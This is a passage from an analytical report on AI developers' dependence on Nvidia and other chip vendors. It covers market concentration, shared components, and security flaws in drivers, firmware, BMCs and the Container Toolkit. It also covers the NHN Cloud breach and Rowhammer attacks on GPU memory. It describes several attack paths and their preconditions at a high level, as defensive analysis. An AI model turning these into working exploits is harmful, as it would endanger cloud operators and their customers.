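| Google | 976,000 | 21.6% | 0.047 |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0% | 0.003 |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9% | 0.002 |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9% | 0.001 |

The squared market shares add up to about 0.48, so the effective number of vendors is 2.1. This market scores about 4,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, nearly twice the level that Geer, Jardine and Leverett call very concentrated.

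Google's production has since grown quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom shipped TPUs with the computing power of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, double the previous quarter's total and about double Google's shipments at the end of 2025. But the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter has been doubling about every nine months. If that trend held, Google's share in the third quarter of 2026 was still about 22 per cent, and the effective number was still a little over two.

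Only a large shift in shares would raise the effective number of vendors much. If Nvidia's share fell to 50 per cent and Google's rose to 30 per cent, with three other vendors splitting the rest equally, the effective number would be 2.8.

### What each developer uses

A chip vendor's share of the world's AI computing power is only a rough guide to how much frontier AI depends on that vendor. Epoch estimates that the five developers with the most computing power used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. The rest went to smaller developers, advertising and recommendation systems, and other uses.

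OpenAI rents its computing power, chiefly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Epoch describes the chips it uses as predominantly Nvidia's. OpenAI's reliance on Nvidia may fall. Air Street Press counts OpenAI contracts for 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, 6 gigawatts of AMD systems and 10 gigawatts of custom chips from Broadcom. If all of this were built, OpenAI's effective number of vendors would rise from close to 1 to about 2.9. Most of it is only contracted so far, although CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom has begun shipping OpenAI's first custom chip.

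Anthropic has the most varied hardware of the five. Trainium2 chips made up roughly half of its capacity at the end of 2025, measured by electrical power, with an uncertainty range of 35 to 70 per cent. Nvidia chips and TPUs made up the rest. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, Anthropic has committed to more than a million TPUs, which it uses mainly for training. In 2026 it also agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre that xAI had built with about 200,000 Nvidia Hopper accelerators.

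Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, relies mainly on TPUs. At the end of 2025, Google as a whole owned TPUs equivalent to about 3.7 million H100s and Nvidia chips equivalent to about 1.2 million. Epoch suggests that Google keeps buying from its rival partly because Nvidia's chips are still the most popular among people who rent AI computing power, so Google's cloud business could lose customers without them.

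Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 Nvidia H100s and built a cluster of 100,000 more for later models. AMD chips provided about a fifth of the computing power Meta owned at the end of 2025, and chips Meta designed itself added little. Public sources do not show how Meta's AI laboratory divides its work between Nvidia and AMD chips.

xAI, now part of SpaceX, comes closest to complete dependence on Nvidia. Its two main data centres, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, both use Nvidia's accelerators.

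| Developer | Computing power at the end of 2025, in H100 equivalents | Main hardware | Effective number of vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | Nvidia | close to 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | TPU | 1.6 for Google as a whole |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | Trainium, TPU and Nvidia | 2.0 to 2.8 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | Nvidia, some AMD | 1.5 for the chips Meta owns |
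| xAI | 0.6 to 0.7 million | Nvidia | close to 1 |

The totals come from Epoch, and the last column applies the earlier formula to Epoch's estimates of each fleet. Anthropic's figure is a range because nobody has published how the company divides the rest of its capacity between Nvidia and Google.

### Chinese laboratories

Chinese developers are moving away from Nvidia, partly because the United States restricts what it can sell them. *Chinese GPU maker Cambricon's Q1 revenue hits $423 million* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen from a peak of 95 per cent to less than 60 per cent. TrendForce, a market-research firm, expects Chinese chips to take nearly 90 per cent of the country's high-end market in 2026. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) finds that Huawei has already overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI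 computing power, at least on paper.

The chips that Chinese laboratories use for training are harder to identify. Fortune (2025) reports that DeepSeek described a model update as tailored to the next generation of Chinese chips. Cambricon, a Chinese chipmaker, has expanded its support for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. But a model that runs on a Chinese chip may have been trained on other chips.

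Chinese chips have so far added only a little variety to the world's supply. Epoch AI's April 2026 estimate put Chinese companies' share of the world's AI computing power at just over 5 per cent, excluding smuggled chips. A later estimate in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, based on customs records, puts about 10 per cent of that power in China. The same page lists Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2.

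### A varied field can contain dependent developers

Epoch's figures for the five developers also give a rough estimate for frontier AI as a whole. The estimate assumes that OpenAI and xAI used only Nvidia chips, DeepMind used only TPUs, and Meta's laboratory had the same mix of chips as the rest of Meta. On these assumptions, Nvidia supplied between 52 and 62 per cent of the five developers' computing power at the end of 2025. The range reflects uncertainty about how many of Anthropic's other chips were Nvidia's. The effective number of vendors was between 2.2 and 2.5, slightly higher than for the market as a whole.

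Frontier AI as a whole depends heavily on Nvidia, although a large part of the field could continue without it. If a flaw disabled every Nvidia accelerator, OpenAI and xAI would lose almost all their computing power. Meta would keep its AMD chips, Anthropic would keep at least its Trainium chips, and DeepMind could go on training.

A flaw in every TPU would stop most of DeepMind's work but leave OpenAI and xAI running. Google's use of TPUs makes the field's hardware more varied, but it doesn't make Google less dependent on a single design. Anthropic also uses TPUs, so it could lose them at the same time as DeepMind.

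The two kinds of dependence cause different harm. A variety of chips across the field can help a government keep some advanced AI services running after a bad firmware release, but a hospital that has built its systems around one developer's model depends on that developer's own hardware. Even Anthropic's three kinds of chip help during an interruption only if its engineers can move urgent work from one to another, which takes time and money to prepare.

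### Components that rival chips share

An effective number of two assumes that the vendors are independent, but they often depend on the same suppliers. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all rely on TSMC to manufacture their advanced accelerators. These four vendors supplied about 97 per cent of the computing power in Voronoi's figures for late 2025, so the effective number of manufacturers was only about 1.06. Huawei is the exception, because US export controls have cut it off from TSMC.

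TSMC also does much of the advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory in one unit. The memory, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies packaging and HBM as the bottlenecks in AI chip production in 2025. If an earthquake or a war stopped TSMC's factories, nearly every vendor's deliveries would stop, but accelerators already in data centres would keep working. A flaw in shared firmware or a shared circuit could affect those accelerators as well.

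| Shared component | Who shares it | What its failure could do |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC's factories and packaging lines | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon | Stop new deliveries |
| HBM from three makers | Nearly all leading accelerators | Stop new deliveries, or spread a memory fault across brands |
| Broadcom's design work | Google's TPUs and OpenAI's custom chip | Delay new chips, or put the same mistake in both |
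| Server management firmware | Servers with accelerators from different vendors | Expose machines already in use |
| Caliptra | Chips from any maker that adopts it | Weaken the startup checks of several brands |
| Large cloud companies | Developers that rent from the same provider | Interrupt several developers at once |

OpenAI's custom chip will reduce its dependence on Nvidia, but Broadcom, which helps to design that chip, also helps to design the TPUs that DeepMind and Anthropic use. The chips are different, so a flaw in one need not appear in the other. A shared flaw is more likely where Broadcom reuses a circuit or a piece of firmware in both.

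A developer that switches from Nvidia to AMD may keep the same management firmware from American Megatrends. It may also keep the same root of trust, if both chips use an open design called Caliptra.

AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia developed Caliptra together so that several companies could use and inspect the same design. Outsiders can also examine it, unlike most of Nvidia's own security hardware. But a mistake that everyone misses would appear in every chip that uses the design, although the makers do not share the keys that sign their firmware.

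Ownership of AI computing power is also concentrated. Epoch estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Developers that use different chips may therefore depend on the same cloud company's staff, networks and administrative accounts. OpenAI has signed deals with Amazon and Google, which are Anthropic's main suppliers.

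### What keeps customers with Nvidia

Software is the best-known reason for this dependence. CUDA is Nvidia's system for programming its accelerators, and engineers have spent nearly two decades writing and tuning code for it. A developer that switches vendors has to adapt that code, retest it and train its staff. Most researchers learn on Nvidia's chips, so the code for new ideas usually works on those chips already.

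Nvidia also sells the links and switches that join accelerators together. An NVL72 rack comes with its network built in, so replacing only the chips is not practical. A customer that wants to switch also needs a rival with enough chips to sell, and the rivals compete with Nvidia for the same packaging lines and memory. Epoch cites one industry analyst who claims that a shortage of TPUs has forced even Google to buy Nvidia accelerators in large quantities.

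Cost gives developers a reason to switch from Nvidia. Epoch cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis that an hour on Google's seventh-generation TPU costs its owner 44 per cent less than an hour on Nvidia's GB200, which has similar speed. Large developers can afford to rewrite software for savings of that size, or they can use the threat of switching to negotiate lower prices. SemiAnalysis estimates that OpenAI cut the cost of its Nvidia computing by about 30 per cent this way, before it had used a single TPU. Such a discount does not make OpenAI's hardware more varied.

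Google has also made switching easier. It is developing TorchTPU, software that lets its TPU chips run programs written in PyTorch, the framework most engineers already use. According to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*, Google now sells TPUs for use in customers' own data centres. Morgan Stanley expects these sales to grow from 0.3 gigawatts in the second half of 2026 to 3.2 gigawatts in 2027.

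## Shared flaws in firmware, drivers and management software

Nvidia publishes a bulletin when it fixes security flaws, so outsiders can check how widely its products share them. It is harder to learn how often attackers have used such flaws, and whether one flaw has ever harmed many AI developers at once.

### Nvidia's bulletins of 30 September 2026

On 30 September 2026 Nvidia disclosed 114 flaws. According to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026), 98 of them were in the display driver and its firmware. Despite its name, the same family of drivers now runs the accelerators in data centres. Nvidia rated 63 of these 98 flaws high severity and 35 medium. Depending on the flaw, an attacker might run their own code, gain extra privileges, crash the machine, or read or alter data.

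The other 16 flaws were in Nvidia's virtual-GPU software, which cloud providers use to divide one accelerator among several virtual machines. One of them had a severity score of 9.9 out of 10. Gizchina's *NVIDIA Delivers Massive Security Patch for Older Graphics Cards* (2026) counts 76 high and 37 medium flaws across both products, so this was the only critical one. Virtual-GPU software deserves attention despite its small share of the flaws, because it helps to isolate customers from one another.

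Two cloud companies could choose rival hypervisors and still depend on the same Nvidia component inside them. Mishra notes in an article about flaws from 2025 that Nvidia's Virtual GPU Manager works with hypervisors from Citrix, VMware and Red Hat, and with Microsoft's Azure Local.

Flaws can also affect several generations of chips and products sold in different markets. Gizchina reports that Nvidia released a September update for gaming cards as old as the GTX 700 series, and for the Tesla V100, a data-centre accelerator from 2017. That update was for Windows, and most AI clusters run Linux, but CVE-2026-24187, a flaw that Nvidia disclosed in May 2026, was in the Linux driver. The UAE Cyber Security Council warned that the flaws in Nvidia's May bulletin affected gaming, workstation and data-centre products. OSG (2026), a network through which research institutions share computers, told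 its members that three branches of the Linux driver needed updates. Servers can share flaws too. In January 2024, Nvidia listed eleven flaws in one critical bulletin that covered both its DGX H100 and its older DGX A100.

Machines that run the same software share its flaws. However, no single machine is likely to have had all 114, because some affected only Windows and others only Linux. An operator that gives each customer a whole accelerator may not need the virtual-GPU software.

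### Why a count of flaws does not measure insecurity

TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* counted 14 flaws in the May 2026 bulletin, about an eighth of September's total. Many of the September flaws had probably been in the driver for years before somebody found them and Nvidia published them together, so the increase doesn't mean the driver became eight times less secure in four months.

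Nvidia assigns CVE numbers to flaws in its own products, and in September 2026 the vulnerability database GCVE counted 326 Nvidia records over the previous 180 days, or nearly two a day. A high count can be a sign that a company works hard to find flaws. One that searched less, or fixed flaws without announcing them, would have a lower count and might be less secure. These counts are therefore an unreliable way to compare chip vendors. Google, for example, has run most of its TPUs in its own data centres, where it can repair internal software without telling outside customers.

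Severity scores can't show how urgent a flaw is for a particular operator. Nvidia describes its ratings as averages over many kinds of installation, according to *NVIDIA Releases Security Fixes for UFM Enterprise and DGX Spark* (Do Son, 2026). The same flaw may be urgent for a cloud company that lets strangers run code on its servers and unimportant for a laboratory with three trusted users.

CVE-2026-24187 is a use-after-free flaw, meaning that the driver keeps using a piece of memory after releasing it. Its severity score of 8.8 is close to critical, and an assessment in GCVE classes its technical impact as total. But the same assessment records no exploitation and lists the attack as not automatable.

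To judge a vendor's security, a buyer would need to know how many serious flaws remain undiscovered, how quickly customers install fixes and how often attackers exploit flaws before they do. Nobody has published good figures on these for AI accelerators.

### Flaws in the tools that manage servers

Some software controls many machines at once, so a flaw in it can do more damage than a flaw on a single server. Nvidia's Infrastructure Controller, for example, automates the setup and recycling of bare-metal servers, which a customer rents whole, without a hypervisor. Security NEXT's *「NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller」に複数の脆弱性* (2026) reports that Nvidia disclosed 14 flaws in the controller on 22 September 2026, with one rated critical, five high and eight medium. They affected the Linux versions up to 1.9, and Nvidia fixed them in version 2.0.

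The critical flaw, CVE-2026-65113, had a severity score of 9.8. Nvidia's programmers had written login credentials into the software. These credentials are the same in every copy, so an intruder who learns them can use them against any operator whose controller they can reach. Other flaws in the set involved missing login checks and faulty certificate checks. Renting a whole server protects a customer from other customers on the same machine but leaves them dependent on tools like this one.

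A month earlier, Nvidia had fixed flaws in Unified Fabric Manager, which administrators use to run the fast networks between servers. The worst had a severity score of 8.8, but an attacker needed a valid login to exploit it. Do Son found no confirmed attacks or public exploit.

Nvidia's boards also have their own management controllers. GBHackers' *NVIDIA Issues Warning About Severe Security Flaws Enabling Code Attacks* (2025) describes two flaws in the firmware of boards that carry eight Hopper accelerators. The more serious one was in the board's management controller. To exploit it, an attacker would have needed administrator access to the server's BMC, and could then have extended that access to the accelerator board.

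Flaws in the BMC itself can affect servers with any brand of accelerator. The best-known recent case is CVE-2024-54085, in the MegaRAC firmware that American Megatrends (AMI) supplies to many server makers. Eclypsium, a firmware security company, found that an attacker could bypass the login check and take control of a server remotely. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10. Eclypsium confirmed it in machines from HPE, Asus and ASRock Rack, including HPE's Cray XD670, which holds eight Nvidia accelerators. It also found more than 1,000 potentially exposed controllers on the open internet.

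AMI released its fix in March 2025, but operators could not install it until their server maker had built it into its own firmware and released an update. Asus did so only in April. In June, CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of flaws that attackers have used, making it the first BMC flaw listed there. CISA did not name the victims or say whether any of them ran AI accelerators.

### The container toolkit flaw of 2025

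Many AI cloud services depend on Nvidia's Container Toolkit, the software that lets containers use its accelerators. At a hacking contest in Berlin in May 2025, researchers at Wiz, a cloud-security company, showed that a malicious container could use a flaw in the toolkit to break out and take full control of the server. Nvidia disclosed the flaw in July as CVE-2025-23266, with a severity score of 9.0 out of 10.

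Wiz estimated that 37 per cent of cloud environments were susceptible. That is a large share for one component, but Wiz sells cloud security, and its estimate covers the environments it could observe rather than all AI developers. The estimate also includes any environment with the vulnerable software, regardless of how exposed it was. Services that ran containers from many customers side by side, which Wiz considered the most serious case, were in much more danger than companies that ran only their own containers.

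Nvidia fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8 of the toolkit and version 25.3.1 of its GPU Operator, a tool that installs the toolkit across a cluster. Users who could not update immediately could turn off the feature that contained the flaw.

S2W's *NVIDIA Vulnerability* (2025) describes an earlier escape flaw in the same toolkit, CVE-2024-0132, which Nvidia patched in September 2024. S2W knew of no attacks that used the flaw. But the patch was incomplete, so even customers who installed it promptly remained exposed until Nvidia published a further fix in February 2025.

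### The breach at NHN Cloud

In late 2026 an intruder broke into South Korea's National AI Data Center in Gwangju through Nvidia's driver, according to NHN Cloud, which runs the site and is one of the country's largest cloud providers. *NHN Cloud Recruits Users for National AI Data Center High-Performance Computing*, a report by Asia Business Daily, described the site as home to the country's largest high-performance computing cluster. About 200 institutions and commercial clients use it, according to Faisal (2026) in *Hackers Breach South Korea's National AI Data Center*. NHN Cloud as a whole has more than 7,200 customers, including the Bank of Korea and government bodies, but it hasn't said that the breach affected all of them.

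An intruder used flaws in Nvidia's driver to enter containers at NHN Cloud's data centre in Gwangju. The first known attempt came at about 05:25 on 29 November. NHN Cloud later found malware at the hypervisor level, and some customers' virtual servers on the affected machines had exchanged traffic with outside computers. *NHN클라우드 광주 데이터센터 해킹…“피해 규모 조사 중”* (이, 2026) quotes the company's notice of 6 December, which disclosed the breach and confirmed unauthorised access and the installation of malware.

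NHN Cloud blocked the addresses involved, isolated the machines the intruder had used, withdrew access rights that might have leaked, and shut off the programming interface of a compromised management tool. It reported the breach to the Korea Internet and Security Agency (KISA) and began to notify affected customers individually. *Удар по фундаменту ИИ* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the company restored access to its interfaces in all regions on the morning of 7 December, while still trying to establish when the intruder had got in.

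| Question | NHN Cloud's account | Not yet public |
|---|---|---|
| How did the intruder enter? | Through flaws in Nvidia's driver, into containers | Which flaws and which driver versions |
| How far did they get? | At least one hypervisor, where they installed malware | How they got there from the containers |
| Whom did it affect? | Customers with virtual servers on the affected machines | How many customers |
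| What did they take? | No confirmed leak of personal data | Whether they took model weights, code or business data |
| Who did it? | No attribution | The intruder's identity and aims |

It is unclear how the intruder got from the containers to the hypervisor, and the answer affects who is to blame. KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* explains that containers share the host's kernel, so a driver flaw could plausibly have given the intruder access to the hypervisor. But a management tool was also compromised, so the intruder may have used the driver only to enter a container, then reached the hypervisor with stolen access rights or through the tool itself. In that case, NHN Cloud's own arrangements would share the blame with Nvidia's software.

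The accounts also differ on the harm. Faisal writes that NHN Cloud acknowledged that content on some customers' servers was exposed, while most other reports mention only the outside traffic and say that no leak of personal data has been confirmed. Even if no personal data leaked, an AI developer's model weights and code, usually its most valuable property, could still have been exposed.

Nobody has established whether the intruder used one of the flaws from Nvidia's September bulletins. ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud’s Hypervisor* (2026) lists five of those flaws as candidates, though Nvidia disclosed many others on the same day. If the intruder used one of them, NHN Cloud had had 60 days to install the fix. If Nvidia didn't know about the flaw, no patch could have stopped the attack, and other operators with the same driver were equally exposed that morning.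 NHN Cloud has said it applied security patches after the breach, so a fix may have existed by then, but it hasn't said what the patches were for.

The breach is strong evidence that attackers can use Nvidia's driver to get into a shared AI data centre, but much weaker evidence for a failure across many operators, because no other company has reported an intrusion through the same flaw. Several customers may have been affected together, but they shared a cloud provider as well as a chip vendor. *英伟达GPU被曝存在漏洞*, a brief report by 钛媒体, notes that NHN Cloud buys most of its AI chips from Nvidia and the rest from Intel and from British and Korean companies. Buying from several vendors didn't prevent the breach, though it may have limited how far the intruder could go.

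### From a shared flaw to a shared failure

Whether a flaw harms many developers at once depends first on the access an attacker needs, which varies widely across the main examples.

| Flaw | What the attacker needs beforehand | Who is most exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Linux driver, CVE-2026-24187 | The ability to run code on the machine | Clouds and universities where strangers share servers |
| Container Toolkit, CVE-2025-23266 | The ability to start a container | Services that run many customers' containers side by side |
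| Unified Fabric Manager, CVE-2026-24170 | A valid login | Operators with many user accounts |
| Infrastructure Controller, CVE-2026-65113 | A network connection to the controller | Operators with a poorly separated management network |
| MegaRAC, CVE-2024-54085 | A connection to the BMC | Operators whose BMCs accept outside connections |

Anyone with a credit card may be able to meet the driver flaw's requirement in a cloud, but in a private cluster the attacker first has to steal an employee's password or slip malicious code into software the employees run. The second method is plausible because a typical AI project relies on software from many outside developers.

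In *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, a post on Nvidia's developer forum, an operator asked whether it had to install the May 2026 patch, since an attacker would need local access. The operator ran accelerators for a financial company on a network with no outside connection. Isolating the network makes an attack much harder and gives the operator more time to patch, but it does not stop an insider or someone who gets an infected file carried in.

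Configuration determines how easily an intruder can exploit the management flaws. If an operator keeps its BMCs and controllers on a separate network that only a few administrators can reach, an intruder must first break in some other way to use even a critical flaw. Ten developers running identical firmware would therefore be hard to compromise together if each had its own well-separated management network. Sharing a cloud provider weakens this protection, since one management network may then serve several of them.

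Cloud providers can also choose how strongly to separate customers. Containers, which share a driver, are the weakest of the common arrangements, and separate virtual machines are stronger. For stronger separation still, a provider can give each customer whole accelerators or a whole server, though this leaves some expensive hardware idle.

### What it costs to patch a training cluster

Operators may have to stop a training job to install a fix on the cluster, but the lost computing time is small compared with a long run. Updating the firmware on the two main trays of a DGX H100 server takes at most 97 minutes, by Nvidia's estimates. If an operator with 10,000 accelerators updated every server at the same time, it would lose about 16,200 accelerator-hours. At an assumed price of $3 per accelerator-hour, that is $48,500, or about 0.1% of the $43.2 million cost of a two-month run on the same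 cluster.

This leaves out the effort of restarting a large job and repeating the work done since the last saved copy of the model. If one server in a hundred fails to restart properly, engineers have to repair or replace about a dozen of the 1,250 machines. A new driver may also change the model's arithmetic slightly, so careful engineers test it before they resume an expensive run. These risks probably explain slow patching better than the stoppage itself does.

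Testing by other companies can delay fixes further. Dassault Systèmes, which makes engineering software, cleared Nvidia's July 2025 driver fix for its customers only on 3 September (*July 2025 NVIDIA Software Driver Fix Security Vulnerabilities*, 2025). Those customers use workstations and virtual desktops, so the delay doesn't measure how fast AI laboratories patch. But any operator whose supplier has to approve a driver faces a similar wait.

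Delays in fixing a flaw matter most when all developers delay for the same reason. If several developers are in the middle of major training runs when Nvidia publishes a serious flaw, they may all postpone the fix in the same weeks. An attacker would then know both the flaw and the likely targets. Developers could reduce this risk by saving the model often during training and agreeing in advance which flaws justify stopping a run immediately.

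### One vendor also means one fix

Standard equipment also has a security advantage. When Nvidia fixes a flaw in its driver, the fix protects thousands of customers, including those who would never have found the flaw themselves. If ten vendors each had their own driver, each would have to find and fix its own flaws, and some would lack the staff or money to do it well.

A dominant product also attracts more people who look for flaws in it. Wiz examined Nvidia's toolkit because so many cloud services used it. According to Mishra, Nvidia credited two outside researchers, Xiaochen Zou and Wolfgang Frisch, with reporting several of its driver flaws. When Nvidia published the May 2026 bulletin, organizations including the UAE government's security council and an American research network issued warnings. A small chipmaker's bulletin might go unnoticed, and its chips might contain as many flaws,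 or more, that nobody has looked for.

The MegaRAC case supports this reply, since AMI's fix had to go through each server maker in turn. The history of the Container Toolkit weakens it, because one incomplete fix left everybody exposed. A single fix also can't remove a physical weakness such as Rowhammer, in which repeatedly reading one part of a memory chip disturbs the data next to it. A faulty or malicious update could also reach every customer through the same channel that delivers good fixes.

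Concentrated scrutiny helps most with flaws that Nvidia finds before attackers do. One team can then write one patch, and the remaining danger comes from customers who install it late. When attackers find a flaw first, the scrutiny comes too late to help, and they can use the same attack on a large number of identical targets. Public evidence suggests that Nvidia finds far more flaws before attackers do than after. Most flaws in its bulletins are not linked to any known attack, although victims do not detect or report every attack.

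### How AI changes the race to find flaws

Finding flaws in drivers and firmware used to take rare experts and months of work. *빠른 해킹은 요란하고, 위험한 해킹은 조용하다* (김, 2026), a column by the head of a Korean security company, describes how the debate in South Korea shifted in April 2026, after news that Anthropic's model Mythos had found a large number of flaws that had gone unnoticed for decades. In late May the government set up a centre for managing vulnerabilities at KISA. The breach at NHN Cloud followed six months later.

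Nvidia's own count rose from 14 driver flaws in May to 98 in September, which fits this timing. AI could explain the rise, but so could a more thorough search by Nvidia's staff or a change in its publishing schedule, and neither Security NEXT nor Gizchina attributes it to AI. No one has shown that the intruder at NHN Cloud used AI to find or exploit the driver flaws.

AI tools could still change the balance between attackers and defenders. They can help either side find unknown flaws, and they can help attackers work out from a published patch what it repaired. Nvidia publishes the source code of its Linux kernel driver, so both sides can search it. When customers all depend on one vendor, it matters more whether Nvidia or an attacker finds a flaw first, because the same flaw threatens every customer and a fix can protect them all.

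Nvidia could fix most of its flaws and still leave an attacker with one that works. Suppose a driver contains 100 serious flaws, and Nvidia finds and fixes 90 of them. If an attacker independently searches the original driver and finds 10, there is about a 67 per cent chance that at least one of those 10 still works. These numbers are invented, and the assumption of independence is too pessimistic if both sides use similar AI models, which will probably find many of the same flaws. That overlap helps Nvidia if it runs the models first, so early access to the strongest models would be very valuable to a dominant chip vendor.

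The time after a patch is released may matter even more. Suppose that every 30 days, half of the operators that still have a flaw install the fix. If attackers need 60 days to turn a published fix into a working attack, a quarter of operators are still exposed when the attacks begin. If AI cuts that time to two days, about 95 per cent are still exposed. Even if half of the remaining operators installed the fix every week, the figure would fall only to 82 per cent. To protect themselves, operators would need to patch exposed machines within a day or two, or rely on defences that work even while a flaw remains unpatched.

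AI can also help with patching by testing a new driver against a developer's code, looking for changes in a model's output and planning the order in which servers restart. This would reduce the risks that make operators cautious, but somebody still has to decide to interrupt a valuable training run.

### Whether many AI developers have been compromised at once

No attacker is publicly known to have used a flaw in Nvidia's chips, firmware or drivers to compromise many AI developers at once. The NHN Cloud breach took place at one operator. Attackers have used the MegaRAC flaw, but there is no public evidence that those attacks hit a group of AI developers.

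The closest precedent involved Ray, an open-source framework for spreading AI work across many machines, which does not come from Nvidia or any other chip vendor. In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers had broken into hundreds of clusters that used Ray. It accepted commands without a login, and the attackers got into clusters whose operators had exposed it to the internet, which its makers said they had never intended. Shared software can therefore lead to break-ins at many organisations that run AI, although here careless set-up determined which ones were affected. Nvidia's drivers are normally behind more barriers than those clusters were.

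The lack of a known case involving Nvidia is only moderately reassuring, because malware in a BMC can escape ordinary security software, and a company that loses model weights may not notice or may prefer not to announce it. NHN Cloud's disclosure did not name the driver flaws. Until the company or Nvidia does, other operators cannot check whether they had the same flaws or whether the same intruder has already used them elsewhere.

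## Side channels and memory faults in shared designs

Some weaknesses lie in the physical design of a chip or its memory and last as long as the hardware does. Working around them usually slows the chip or reduces its usable memory. Updating the firmware on a large cluster uses up about 0.1 per cent of the computing time in a two-month training run. A remedy that slows every chip by 10 per cent loses a hundred times as much, and the loss continues indefinitely. An operator with 1,000 accelerators would need 111 more to get the same work done.

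Researchers have published two main kinds of physical attack on AI chips. Memory faults let one program change another's data, and side channels leak information about one program to another through traces such as timing.

### Rowhammer and error-correcting memory

Memory chips store each bit as an electrical charge in a cell, and the cells lie in rows. The charges leak, so the chip constantly refreshes them. If a program accesses one row often enough between refreshes, it can disturb the neighbouring rows until a bit there flips. The program does not need permission to access the data it damages. This effect, called Rowhammer, is not specific to Nvidia, and researchers have demonstrated it on the memory of ordinary computers for more than a decade.

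Newer memory can be easier to attack because manufacturers pack the cells more tightly. *GDDRHammer*, by Hu, Brown and colleagues, cites measurements in which the first bit flip took about 139,000 accesses in DDR3, an older type of computer memory, but about 10,000 in its successor, DDR4.

Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with the data. In the common design, any two valid patterns of bits differ in at least four places. After a single flip, the pattern is still closest to the original, so the hardware can restore it. Two flips may leave it halfway between valid patterns, so the hardware can detect the error but not repair it. Three flips may leave it only one bit away from a different valid pattern, and the hardware then changes it to that pattern without signaling that the data is wrong.

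On Nvidia's workstation cards, the check bits for error correction take up about 6 per cent of the memory, or 3 of the 48 gigabytes on an RTX A6000. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) measured that error correction slowed machine-learning programs by 3 to 10 per cent. For these reasons, it is often turned off. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) found two cloud providers that rented out these cards with error correction disabled by default.

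### From eight flipped bits to control of the server

*GPUHammer* describes the first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card. With error correction off, University of Toronto researchers flipped eight bits in the part of an RTX A6000's GDDR6 graphics memory that they tested.

A single bit flip can ruin a model by changing the scale of one weight. The models in the experiment stored their weights in a 16-bit format, in which five bits set the scale of the number. Changing the highest of those five from 0 to 1 multiplies a typical weight by 65,536, so 0.01 becomes about 655. The researchers tried four of their flips on five image-recognition models. Two hit this bit and cut accuracy from as much as 80 per cent to below 0.5 per cent, while the other two hit less important bits and did almost no harm. The attack required the attacker and the victim to share the card.

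Nvidia confirmed the problem. TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs* reports that the company advised customers to turn on error correction. Error correction would have stopped this attack because it repairs single bit flips.

In April 2026 two other teams showed that the danger went beyond damaged models. Hu and colleagues tested 25 cards and found bit flips on 16 of 17 RTX A6000s but on none of the eight cards from the next generation, Ada. The 16 vulnerable cards averaged 1,032 flips per gigabyte. On an A6000, an ordinary program took about a minute to gain access to all of the server's main memory, which gave it complete control of the machine.

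Wan's *GeForge* (2026) reports a similar takeover and adds a consumer card, the RTX 3060, to the list of vulnerable models. Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system* counts 1,171 bit flips on that card and 202 on an RTX A6000. Both teams' takeovers worked only with the server's IOMMU, a hardware unit that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach, switched off. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) notes that it is off by default.

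*GPUBreach*, also from Toronto, describes an attack that doesn't need that condition. An ordinary program on an RTX A6000 took control of the server even with the IOMMU on, because Nvidia's driver trusted data that a compromised card could overwrite. The researchers also copied secret keys and a language model's weights from the card's memory. When they reported the attack to Nvidia in November 2025, the company replied that it might update its Rowhammer notice.

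All of these attacks assumed that error correction was off. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reported a far more intense form of Rowhammer that worked on the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. With error correction off, it produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte. The most vulnerable card, the A5000, had 306 double flips and two triple flips in the part of its memory that was tested.

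Chance explains most of those double flips. If *n* flips land at random among *N* blocks of memory, about *n*²/(2*N*) blocks receive two. The tested part of the A5000 had about 94,400 flips among 16.8 million blocks, so the expected number of double flips is 266, close to the 306 found. In one of Hu and colleagues' tests, with 379 flips among 33.6 million blocks, the expected number is 0.002. Ten times as many flips produce a hundred times as many double flips, so error correction that looked safe against the early attacks failed against a much stronger one.

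The attack caused about one uncorrectable error an hour on an A6000 with error correction on. Each error stopped everything running on the card until somebody reset it. The researchers estimate that a cloud server under this attack would be out of service for about five and a half hours a day. They also gained full control of the server with error correction on, after four days of preparation on that particular card.

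| Study | Cards with flips | Flips per gigabyte | Most serious result | Nvidia's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GPUHammer* | RTX A6000 | 16 | Ruined a model's accuracy | Advised turning on error correction |
| *GDDRHammer* | RTX A6000 | 1,032 on average | Control of the server, IOMMU off | Its 2025 advice still applied |
| *GeForge* | RTX 3060, RTX A6000 | 18 on the A6000 | Control of the server, IOMMU off | Its 2025 advice still applied |
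| *GPUBreach* | RTX A6000 | 45 | Control of the server, IOMMU on | Replied that it might update its notice |
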